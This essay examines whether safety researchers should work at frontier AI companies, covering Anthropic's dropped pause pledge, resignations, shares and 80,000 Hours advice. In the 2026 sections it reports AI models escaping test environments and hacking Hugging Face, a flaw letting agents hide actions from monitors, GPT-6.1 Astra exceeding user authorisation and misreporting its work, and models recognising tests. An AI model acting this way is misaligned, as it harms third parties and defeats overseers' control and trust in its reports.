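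Customers' use of ChatGPT competed with OpenAI's safety research for computer chips, although no customer asked OpenAI to deprive a safety team of them. Answering users' questions takes the same sort of chips as research does. Every popular product therefore meant that OpenAI had to give up more to keep its promise of chips to the superalignment team, since those chips could have served users or trained the next model.

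Even if OpenAI had kept its promise exactly, the team's share of the company's total computing power would have shrunk as the company grew. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 1,000 units three years later. The team would still get 20 per cent of the original amount, but those 20 units would be only 2 per cent of the new total.

A defender of the revenue version could reply that two per cent of a very large company's computing power may be more than any university group will ever have, and that OpenAI might have had much less to offer without ChatGPT's success. This is a fair point about research that needs a lot of computing power. But OpenAI never published how much the team received, so nobody can check whether the team was better off there than it would have been at a poorer institution that kept its word.

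### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards as models became more capable and committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, removing that commitment and promising instead to publish plans for improving safety and regular risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer hold back development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

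The pressure for this change came from rivals, and there is no sign that customers asked for it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself on its own while competitors raced ahead. The careful player in Tan's model reasons the same way, treating its belief that its rival is more dangerous as a reason to keep going.

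Anthropic made the promise when it had hardly any sales and withdrew it after a year in which it had earned $4.59 billion. If revenue makes it easier for a company to be cautious, the promise should have become easier to keep. A richer company can survive a pause more comfortably, but it also has more customers to lose and more investors who expect growth. It may also be relevant that governments had done less to slow the race than Anthropic had hoped.

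Some safety-minded people defend the change as more honest. They argue that if the company was never going to stop while its rivals continued, the old promise gave outsiders false comfort, and detailed reports may be more useful. There is no public record of Anthropic stopping a training run because of the promise, so it is impossible to know how much protection was lost by dropping it.

### The pauses of 2026

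Both companies did pause some of their work later that year. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training the next month and moved resources to safety. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) puts the pause in one type of training at two weeks.

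A second pause followed in September, after another OpenAI model that the company had meant to keep offline got onto the internet during training. Monitoring software alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then halted training, testing and some other uses of its most capable models. It restarted on 1 October, after using teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments and fixing the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement about these tests.

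Anthropic also had incidents involving its own models. In an August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. It did so six months after removing its promise to pause, so a company can evidently stop without a written commitment.

These decisions support the case for working inside the companies. Only an employee could have halted the run or built the monitoring that raised the alarm in September.

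These cases are weaker evidence that a company will give up sales for safety. OpenAI's September pause covered training and internal use, so customers could keep using the models it had already released. The company lost 11 days of progress, which is about 3 per cent of a year.

A company that has just hacked a stranger also has reasons to stop that are unrelated to its safety staff's influence. Its engineers need to find the security hole, and its lawyers will expect lawsuits. OpenAI soon faced many. On 14 October eight state attorneys general announced coordinated suits against it over harm to users, as *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes. On 16 November California sued over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who blames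 a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety".

No court has yet tested Bonta's allegation. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state suits cannot have caused the pauses, because they came later, but OpenAI was already defending the cases over GPT-4o and had good reason to expect more lawsuits. The best comparison would be a company that had a similar accident but no large user base and little fear of the courts, and no such case is on public record.

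Outsiders also found problems that OpenAI's staff had missed. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported in October that their trial review had found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that they had not verified the fixes. The reviewers needed OpenAI's cooperation, but they did not have to work there.

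### A model that OpenAI didn't release

In late September 2026, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests, the model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, but it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that it "didn’t quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

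Customers want AI agents to finish the job and to respect the limits they set, and these two qualities were in conflict here. Customers complain if an agent gives up halfway, and OpenAI had been trying to fix what it called "model laziness". But an agent that won't give up may also ignore its user's limits, which Jain called a trade-off.

The decision differed from the one about GPT-4o in April 2025. Both times, an update had qualities that users would like, but people inside the company had found something wrong with its behaviour. In 2025 they had only an impression that the model was off, and the company went with the user tests. Their concerns prevailed in 2026, when they had test results and a standard that the model had failed to meet.

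ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled between the two decisions, and the larger audience may be part of why OpenAI became more careful, as a supporter of the multiplier version might argue. But over the same period OpenAI also went through lawsuits, the Hugging Face attack and a public embarrassment over flattery, and it promised to let behavioural problems block a launch. Any of these could have made it more careful even without the growth in users.

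The kind of safety problem also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to hold the model back, because business customers will not pay for long for an agent that misreports its own work. The commercial loss was also limited, because the company could still sell the earlier GPT-6 Astra, although the UK AI Security Institute had found that model more likely than its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that OpenAI would go on refining the underlying model, so the decision postponed a product without ending the research behind it. A harder test would be a model that customers loved, that behaved reliably in ordinary use and that worried only the people who study catastrophic risks.

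### Employees ask for a slower pace

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter about the speed of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. By September, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were themselves calling for slower development and stronger safety measures.

The companies' users seem to have contributed little, if anything, to this. The signatories had influence mainly because their employers would struggle to replace them and because they knew the technology from the inside. Employees of a company with excellent models but few customers would have had much the same influence. A professor could have written the same letter, but she would have had less influence because no AI company risked losing her as an employee.

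Endorsing the letter also required little sacrifice. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months later, and Anthropic continued towards its stock market listing. The companies weren't necessarily being hypocritical, since a company can sincerely want everybody to slow down while refusing to do so alone. Anthropic's reasoning for changing its policy in February was close to this. But such an endorsement shows little about what a company will do if its rivals carry on. Showing that the letter mattered would require finding a decision that changed because of it, such as a company delaying a planned training run before anything went wrong.

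### Did rivals copy Anthropic's safety policy?

The usual example of a race to the top is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because other companies later published similar documents. These documents describe which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. The timing is consistent with Anthropic's policy having prompted the others, but it is also consistent with another explanation.

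| Company | First published policy | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Britain was preparing a summit on AI safety and asking companies for their policies |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | The British summit had ended the month before |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | A second summit, in Seoul, opened four days later |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (a draft) | February 2025 | The deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul fell that month |

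At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including these seven or their parent companies, promised to publish safety policies before the next summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all did so within days of the deadline, which suggests that the deadline influenced them more than admiration for Anthropic did. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, now asks developers of the most capable models for a safety framework, and a California law has required large developers to publish one since January 2026. A company that publishes a policy now may only be complying with these rules.

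Anthropic may still have influenced what governments asked for, since officials can more easily demand a safety policy when one company has already written one and stayed in business. OpenAI's policy, which came three months after Anthropic's and before the Seoul promise, is the most likely case of direct imitation. But Anthropic shares credit for the idea with the organisation now called METR, which had no product or customers. METR helped Anthropic develop its policy and proposed such policies to the whole industry in the same month that Anthropic published its own.

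The timing also fits poorly with the revenue version of the argument. Amodei has said that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from nothing to about $100 million during 2023, so the company's most influential safety document dates from when it had almost no commercial success. To be taken seriously, the company needed a capable model and investors' money, but not hundreds of millions of users.

Companies can also copy one another in weakening safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The following year Anthropic made its own restraint depend on what competitors did, so each company could cite the other's conduct as a reason to do less.

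AI companies can take years to copy a good practice from a competitor. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI still had no such test in its release process in April 2025, although it had far more users who could be hurt. It hurried to add one only after the GPT-4o update embarrassed the company.

The most promising recent example of a race to the top is from September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Altman was responding to a specific offer from a competitor, as a race to the top should work. But OpenAI had just had two serious accidents and may have wanted outside evaluators anyway, for its own sake or for its reputation.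 The example will be stronger evidence if the evaluators get enough access to find something the companies would rather not publish.

### What company researchers study

A safety researcher who joins a company gains access to its models but may have less freedom to choose what she studies. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classified 80 safety papers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released between January 2022 and July 2024. Much of the work concerned better ways of training models on human feedback, understanding what happens inside a model, and testing models for dangerous behaviour.

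They found few or no papers on three other topics, and they did not expect the companies' incentives to change that. The first was multi-agent safety, which studies what can go wrong when many AI systems interact. The second was deliberately creating small misbehaving models to study, much as biologists study diseased mice. The third was designing systems that are safe from the outset.

The forecast has had mixed success. Anthropic has since published several prominent studies of models that misbehave under experimental conditions, so a commercial company did more work on one of the neglected topics. The prediction about multi-agent safety looks better. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that capable agents could now "collaborate through unapproved channels". Delaney and colleagues had identified a real gap in research, though more work on it might not have prevented the attack.

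No one appears to have repeated their count with papers from 2026. The closest later study is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), in which Strauss and colleagues compared safety papers from five large companies and six American universities up to March 2025. They found that the companies increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release, and paid less attention to what happens once people use them. Persuasive and addictive features were among the neglected subjects.

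Counting papers is a crude measure. It gives a two-page note the same weight as a year's work, and it omits research that companies keep private, sometimes for good reasons such as not helping criminals. University researchers also follow fads.

Companies sometimes study awkward questions about their users. In late 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, although their troubles may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it. This research would have been difficult without the company's help. OpenAI published the findings in March 2025. The following month it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, which users had returned to more often in tests.

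## Testimony and surveys: why researchers join, refuse and leave

Carlini and Carlsmith have both explained at length why they joined Anthropic, and neither gives the number of users as a reason. If an AI product's popularity gave researchers a duty to help make it, one would expect some of those who joined to say so. People who left mention customers and revenue more often, usually as part of what went wrong.

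### Why people joined

Carlini moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in March 2025 and explained his choice in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025). He could instead have started a security non-profit, which several funders were interested in supporting, or applied for a university post. He chose Anthropic mainly because he studies the security of large models, and at a company that trains them he could influence a model's design before its release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at supervising other people's. Finally, he could leave a company after two months without harming anyone else, whereas a non-profit would have needed him for two or three years.

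Carlini's main reason for joining Anthropic is early access to its models, and that reason would be nearly as strong if the models had few customers. It may not apply to every recruit, though. Carlini spent more than twenty hours talking to Anthropic's staff, from the founders to junior researchers, and he admits that he received assurances about his research that another applicant might not get. He was leaving Google DeepMind because it had become harder to get his papers approved, so he knew that a company can give researchers access to its models and still obstruct their research.

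Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help write Claude's constitution. He thought his background suited the work, and he wanted to see firsthand an industry he had written about from a distance. He took seriously the objection that a better constitution might not prevent the worst outcomes, because an AI system that tried to seize power would probably already be disobeying its constitution, but he still thought the work was worth trying.

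His closest reference to the market is his claim that the stakes of this work are rising as AI gains influence over society. This is a mild form of the multiplier version, and it supports taking one particular job. He is wary of the revenue version. He lists useful things a frontier company can do, such as sharing safety research and supporting regulation, but he doesn't want to rely on Anthropic to do them when they would seriously damage its business.

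Both men said publicly what would make them reconsider. Carlini committed to one year and said he should probably rethink his decision completely if it began to look possible that full artificial general intelligence would arrive within two or three years. Carlsmith wrote that he would have a strong reason to leave if the job stopped him from writing publicly as much as he wanted. He also said he hoped that if he came to think joining was a mistake, he would simply admit it and leave.

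Such conditions help only if somebody can tell when they apply. Carlini's one-year limit is the clearest, because a date is hard to reinterpret. His condition about artificial general intelligence is looser, because a person's ideas of what looks possible and what would count as general intelligence can change gradually.

According to Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that many of the company's recruits came because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice.

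Amodei has an obvious interest in this story, and candidates have an interest in telling a future employer that they admire its principles. If he is right, though, a race to the top can depend more on people companies want to hire than on customers. Amodei says only that something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media. A researcher could also use his method on Anthropic by turning down an offer and telling the company exactly which practices put her off.

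### Why people left

When Jan Leike left OpenAI's superalignment team in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month he joined Anthropic, which also sells a chatbot. So he objected to OpenAI's priorities, but was evidently willing to work for a company that sells AI products.

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers had left both companies, with two more departures becoming public in a single week in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI as it began to test advertising in ChatGPT. She wrote in a New York Times essay that she didn't think advertising was wrong in itself. But she saw ChatGPT's popularity as part of the danger, because people had told it about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that a company that depended on advertising would be tempted to exploit what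 it knew.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, gave much broader reasons for leaving. He wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He planned to study poetry. Because he blamed no particular product or decision, his letter is little help to another researcher deciding whether to take a job at Anthropic.

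Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there, attracted far more attention. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports that he had moved from OpenAI that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. That makes him the kind of recruit Amodei describes.

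Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but felt they had to get there first because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He also argued that a private company shouldn't take such a gamble on everyone's behalf, according to Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, which printed much of his post in Croatian. He wanted very strong evidence that no better path existed before anyone took that gamble. He was fairly hopeful that American companies could agree on a slower pace.

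His evidence is weaker on Anthropic's conduct. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead. He expected that it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners. He may well be right, but an outsider could make the same prediction. His experience counts for more when he describes the models, which he said now routinely recognise when they are being tested.

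By November Coxon was less sure that he should have left. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he had "not been convinced" he wouldn't have done more good by staying to do safety research, and that he might even go back. Staying for that reason would have meant changing jobs within the company, since pretraining makes models more capable. So he could have been right to stop doing pretraining but wrong to leave Anthropic.

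His departure probably had some effect. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (Hindustan Times) recounts that the heads of rival companies agreed within days that development should slow down. But both companies had already endorsed the employees' letter on that subject in July, and the attack on Hugging Face had already frightened people. The tenth researcher to resign with the same warning will also get less attention.

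### A leaver who had trusted Anthropic

Shaya Zarkesh stayed longer than Coxon and wrote more about his own thinking. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, trained models to operate computers, and later led a team that built tools for the company's researchers. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) says he left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

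He had joined because he thought the builders of advanced AI should be people who understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. He still believes that Anthropic's leaders care deeply about the world. His complaint is about where that belief led:

1. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead.
2. Staff can then justify weakening a safety principle whenever keeping it might cost Anthropic its position.
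3. The justification depends on thinking badly of the rivals, so staff have a motive to go on thinking badly of them.

In Tan's model, the careful player launches because it distrusts its rival. Zarkesh in effect adds that wanting to launch may also make the player more distrustful. He noticed this in himself: "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". Coxon also thought that people were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China.

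In one of Zarkesh's examples, Anthropic decided to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which it keeps no copy of what a business customer sends to its models, then changed its mind. He presents this as a safety policy giving way to competition. Keeping records can help a company detect misuse, but many businesses would prefer that nobody kept them, so customer demand may have contributed to the reversal.

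The letter credits Anthropic with a good deal, including delaying its next large pretraining run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. A defender of the company could say these are the costly choices Zarkesh had hoped for when he joined. He replies, in effect, that they must be weighed against the company's part in speeding up the race and its hostility to rivals it needs to cooperate with, though he doesn't try to quantify either side.

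### Same fears, different choices

People who stay may be just as frightened as people who leave. After Coxon resigned, two Anthropic employees publicly supported much of what he had said. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Nolan reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. The other, Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said senior employees were the most worried and that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

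Marks treats commercial pressure as a cause of the danger and doesn't offer it as a reason to take part. Both men nevertheless kept their jobs. So someone's resignation doesn't show that they think AI is more dangerous than their former colleagues do. Coxon and Hubinger may disagree mainly about where a worried person can be most useful, and even Coxon has doubts about that.

Coxon and Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, seem to agree that AI companies care what their staff think. Coxon said at Stanford that the companies talk about slowing down only to prevent a mass exodus of employees. Wiblin wants more staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he thinks this works partly because companies are afraid that employees will come to see them as the bad guys and then be hard to keep or replace.

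### How students justify their choices

Well-known AI researchers can usually find another good job, but students looking for their first one have less freedom. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) examined how students reason about their job choices. It surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, and most of its results concern the 90 who had just graduated or were in their fourth year.

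The students listed companies they had applied to and ranked what they wanted from a job. They then said how much they would mind working for the military, or for a company that exploited its workers, damaged the environment, invaded people's privacy or harmed their mental health. If a student minded one of these things and had applied to a company with a record of it, the survey gave her examples and asked her to explain.

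Pay ranked first of the six listed factors, with an average position of 2.31, where 1 is the most important. Ethical concerns ranked last, at 5.01. Sixty-five per cent of students had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Of those who had applied to a company despite a relevant concern, 55 per cent said they were now less likely to apply there.

About a fifth of the students whose plans didn't change said that salary and prestige outweighed their concerns, and about as many thought it impossible to avoid companies that did such things. Some were desperate for any job. A company's fame attracted applicants because a famous name improves a CV. These students saw its success as an advantage to themselves, not as a reason to feel obliged to its customers.

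Students also commonly argued that somebody else would do the job if they didn't. One thought the company would hire a cheaper replacement who would do much worse work. Abdalla and colleagues give no percentage where they discuss this argument, so it is unclear how many students relied on it.

Students may also overestimate how easily a company could replace them. Those surveyed generally thought their field cared less about these issues than they did. For example, 22 per cent felt strongly about their work being used to invade privacy, but only 1 per cent thought this was the typical view in their field. On harm to mental health, the figures were 23 and 6 per cent. If students underestimate other applicants' scruples, they will be too confident that someone else would take a job they refuse.

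Part of this gap may be real, because people who answer an unpaid survey may care more than those who ignore it. The sample is also small. The study covered large technology companies in general and did not cover the risk of an AI catastrophe, so it shows how applicants excuse a job they have doubts about, but not how many safety-minded researchers do the same.

### What pay and colleagues do to judgement

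Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt frontier AI development. She argues that a job at an AI company changes what people believe, through their salary, their shares and the people they spend time with. The sums are large enough to matter. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many Anthropic employees will become millionaires when they sell their shares, and that many can't sell most of them until spring 2027.

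Suppose an employee owns one hundred-thousandth of a company worth $1.5 trillion, a stake of $15 million. If a delayed launch cut the share price by 10 per cent, she would lose $1.5 million. She may have very little say over the launch, so her shares give her little motive to argue for it dishonestly, but they still give her a strong motive to *believe* that the model is safe. A director has the same motive and can also decide whether to delay the launch.

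When Carlsmith announced his move, a commenter asked why he would accept shares, since he might have to judge whether a model was safe to release. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He planned to accept the shares for the time being so that he could donate money, help his family, and have security and freedom in later career choices. He intended to keep his spending low enough that he could afford to leave, or for the shares to lose their value.

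Giving the money away removes only part of the conflict of interest. An employee who will donate everything no longer gains personally from a high share price, but the charities she cares about do. Anthropic increases this effect by matching employees' donations. According to one member of staff, it adds three times what fairly early employees donate, for up to half of their shares.

Another employee who took part in the discussion didn't think his shares affected him much. He said he never noticed himself thinking about them when he argued inside Anthropic for something that would cost it money. A critic answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted this, but thought his colleagues, his secure and respected job, and the pleasure of having inside knowledge put far more pressure on his judgement than the shares did.

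Zarkesh's experience supports him. He writes that he didn't see the full extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left, because the clever and well-meaning people around him shared his biases. But he then spent three months having hundreds of conversations with staff at other AI companies, people in AI safety and journalists, and their views may have influenced him too. Elmore presumably also spends much of her time with people who agree with her, although she doesn't stand to make millions by agreeing with them.

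Carlsmith took some precautions against this kind of influence. He had published his main views on AI before he joined, so readers can compare them with what he says later, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with Anthropic. He didn't rule out moving closer to his colleagues' opinions, because they might be right. That seems reasonable, though his reasons for a change would be more convincing if they also persuaded people with no shares in the company.

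Money also complicates the testimony of researchers who leave. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any shares, so he had nothing to gain there from pleasing his employer. But he kept his shares in OpenAI, and when a Stanford professor asked him why, he said he liked money and agreed that it was "blood money". The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #195* that he has since pledged to donate his equity. Keeping the shares didn't make his warning false, since if anything he was criticising a company whose success would have made him richer.

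### What insiders can't say

Carlsmith showed his announcement to communications staff at both his old and new employers before publishing it. Carlini kept the details of his complaints about Google DeepMind private. Readers can't check what either man left out, though neither was necessarily hiding anything important.

Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take back shares that departing employees had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign although he expected it to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists revealed it, and he kept the shares. Former employees who said nothing before then may have been content, or they may have signed an agreement not to criticise the company.

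Confidentiality still limits what researchers can say about the most sensitive subjects. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of telling an outside researcher about the internal designs of its models. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns, while the researchers said the company had never told them in writing what they had mishandled.

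The three had been warning colleagues about possible new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand. Nobody outside OpenAI can assess that warning without knowing something about the designs, which its staff are not allowed to discuss. Companies have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since a leaked design could help a less careful rival. Anthropic likewise excluded model designs when it gave METR's staff nearly the same access as its own employees.

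80,000 Hours asked people in the field in 2022 whether someone who wanted to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities. It published their answers without names, and they disagreed. Experts can be franker when anonymity removes some of the risk of speaking, but readers can't tell which of them hold shares in an AI company or were recently turned down for a job at one.

The public statements also come from an unusual minority. Suppose 1,000 safety-minded people work at a company and 200 come to think it does more harm than good. Of those 200, 150 stay because they hope to improve it or want their shares to vest, 45 leave quietly, and 5 publish letters. An outsider will see five critics and may assume everyone else is satisfied. But if the letters are eloquent and the 800 who think the company does good see no need to write anything, the outsider may instead assume that most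 safety-minded employees agree with the critics.

People who turn down a job are even harder to count, because few of them publicly explain why. Surveys could reach them, but the best-known surveys of AI researchers ask mostly about the technology. In the 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, for example, the typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent. A more useful survey would ask everyone who had received an offer from a frontier AI company, including those who refused, for their reasons before they knew how the company's shares had performed.

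## Career advice: how the argument bears on a choice of job

A researcher deciding on a job offer can't wait for such a survey, but she can consult 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that reconsidered its view of replaceability in 2015. It has published guidance on jobs at frontier AI companies since 2023 and has become more cautious about them. Neither the original guidance nor its revision lists a company's number of users as a reason to join.

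### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

In its first review, in June 2023, 80,000 Hours summed up its recommendation as "it's complicated". It thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed reasonably inclined towards safety, and it wasn't confident enough to recommend one over another. It expected people early in their careers to gain mainly career capital, meaning skills, contacts and a reputation that would make them more useful later. It guessed that speeding up AI was probably harmful overall, but thought many jobs advancing AI capabilities, especially junior ones, would do no harm. It was also prepared to recommend some that might do harm.

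80,000 Hours substantially rewrote the review in August 2024 as *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised 2024). The charity explained that events since the first version had made it more worried about the companies, and most of the events it lists happened at OpenAI. The board had dismissed Sam Altman for alleged dishonesty, but he returned and replaced the board after employees threatened to leave. Several senior safety staff then resigned over a lack of support.

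80,000 Hours' recommendation is still "it's complicated", but much of the detail has changed. In 2023 it said "many" roles had a high potential to reduce risk, and in 2024 it said only "some" did. It no longer lists the chance to shape a company's approach to safety as an advantage, and it now thinks wanting to influence the culture probably shouldn't be a big reason for joining. In 2023 its list of jobs to avoid included marketing, commercialisation, fundraising and work on training very large models more efficiently. The list now covers most jobs at the company, including product, design, sales and personnel, unless the applicant trusts the leadership enough to "feel awesome" about helping it.

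80,000 Hours also returned to the excuse that somebody else would do a harmful job anyway. It now argues that a job offer is evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the runner-up, and so do more harm. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent.

In one passage, 80,000 Hours accepts the revenue version of the argument on one condition. If a company is responsible enough to stay at the frontier while reducing risk overall, helping it succeed could be very valuable, even in a job unrelated to safety. But the charity adds that all the companies face the same huge commercial pressure, which will make them behave more alike. An applicant who relies on this passage therefore needs evidence that her company is different, and 80,000 Hours suggests looking at what the company has spent or given up, not at what its staff believe.

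In early September 2026 the review still had its 2024 text, with small edits, and no later rewrite is known. Its list of the leading companies dates from "summer 2024", and the latest concerns it raises about OpenAI are from 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face. 80,000 Hours has put its newer advice elsewhere. *What should you do next?*, a page for viewers of the charity's video about OpenAI, tells staff at frontier companies that they have rare influence which may soon disappear. It gives three examples from OpenAI. In one, current employees complained about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. The other two are people who left, including Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute.

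The tone became more urgent in the autumn. According to the summary in 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026), Rob Wiblin urged company staff in October to move immediately unless their current project was their best chance to delay recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, or to make it less dangerous. On 30 November his colleague Luisa Rodriguez, in *It’s still up to us in 2027*, asked listeners who could work on AI safety to apply for several jobs before Christmas. She passed on the view of Claire Zabel, of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, that most people should influence AI companies as employees or outside advocates, work on policy that can move very fast, or do safety research that produces useful results quickly.

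Zabel also thinks that for people already at a frontier company, how they use their voice might matter more than anything else they do there. This is compatible with the 2024 warning about influence, because an engineer with four years of colleagues' trust can use it right away, while a newcomer would have to earn it first.

The urgency of switching jobs depends on a forecast of how much time is left to make a difference. If there is only a year, and switching takes three months, a researcher has nine useful months, and waiting one month loses a ninth of them. If there are ten years, the same delay loses less than 1 per cent of the useful time, and a job that mainly builds career capital becomes much more attractive. Rodriguez admits that there may be more time than she fears.

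80,000 Hours also discloses two ties that could bias its advice in different directions. Coefficient Giving, one of its largest funders, supports some of the outside groups that Rodriguez recommends, and a co-founder of Coefficient Giving is married to Anthropic's president.

### Which OpenAI jobs it still lists

80,000 Hours also runs a job board, and in 2024 critics asked it to remove OpenAI. They argued that readers would take any listing as an endorsement and that anyone good enough for OpenAI's safety teams had already heard of the company. The charity instead restricted OpenAI's listings to security and direct safety work. It reasoned that even if OpenAI were reckless, the world would be better off if nobody stole its models.

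The board's OpenAI page showed 30 openings in March 2026, all in safety, policy or security. In the accompanying note, 80,000 Hours says it does "not recommend almost any roles" at the company and is confident only about those in safety and security, so it was listing the policy jobs without the same confidence. It still lists OpenAI because the company might build AGI within a decade, and its safety and security staff could then be extremely important.

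### Chughtai's list

Bilal Chughtai's *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* (2025) lists the considerations he weighed before taking a job on a frontier AI company's safety team.

His main reasons in favour are access and a short route to impact. Employees can test models that the public hasn't seen and run experiments that need a lot of computing power. When an outsider discovers something, somebody at the company has to read it, believe it and act on it. An employee at least has a manager whose job includes arguing for her work. One commenter thought people exaggerate the technical advantages, because a company's systems allow bigger experiments but make small ones more annoying.

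Chughtai also expected talented colleagues and good mentors, but he was less hopeful about having influence. Very senior people at OpenAI had pressed for more attention to safety and eventually left. Staff do have power when they act together, but in 2023 they used it to get Altman reinstated as chief executive after the board had removed him.

One reason not to join, Chughtai points out, is that some important work has to happen outside the companies. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research can argue publicly that a company should not have released a model, which its own employees can rarely do. He adds that outsiders have more freedom to try something new, and that most promising approaches to safety began outside the companies and were adopted by them later. Redwood Research, for example, pioneered AI control, a set of methods for using a model safely even if it is trying to misbehave.

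Far more people want to join these safety teams than the companies can hire. Chughtai also doubts that a whole generation of able, worried people should work at the same few places, on the same problems, and come to hold similar views. But he would rather have them there than people who care only about status. These two views are easier to reconcile for one person than for the whole field. If a post has ten good applicants, one of them can look elsewhere without leaving it to a careerist.

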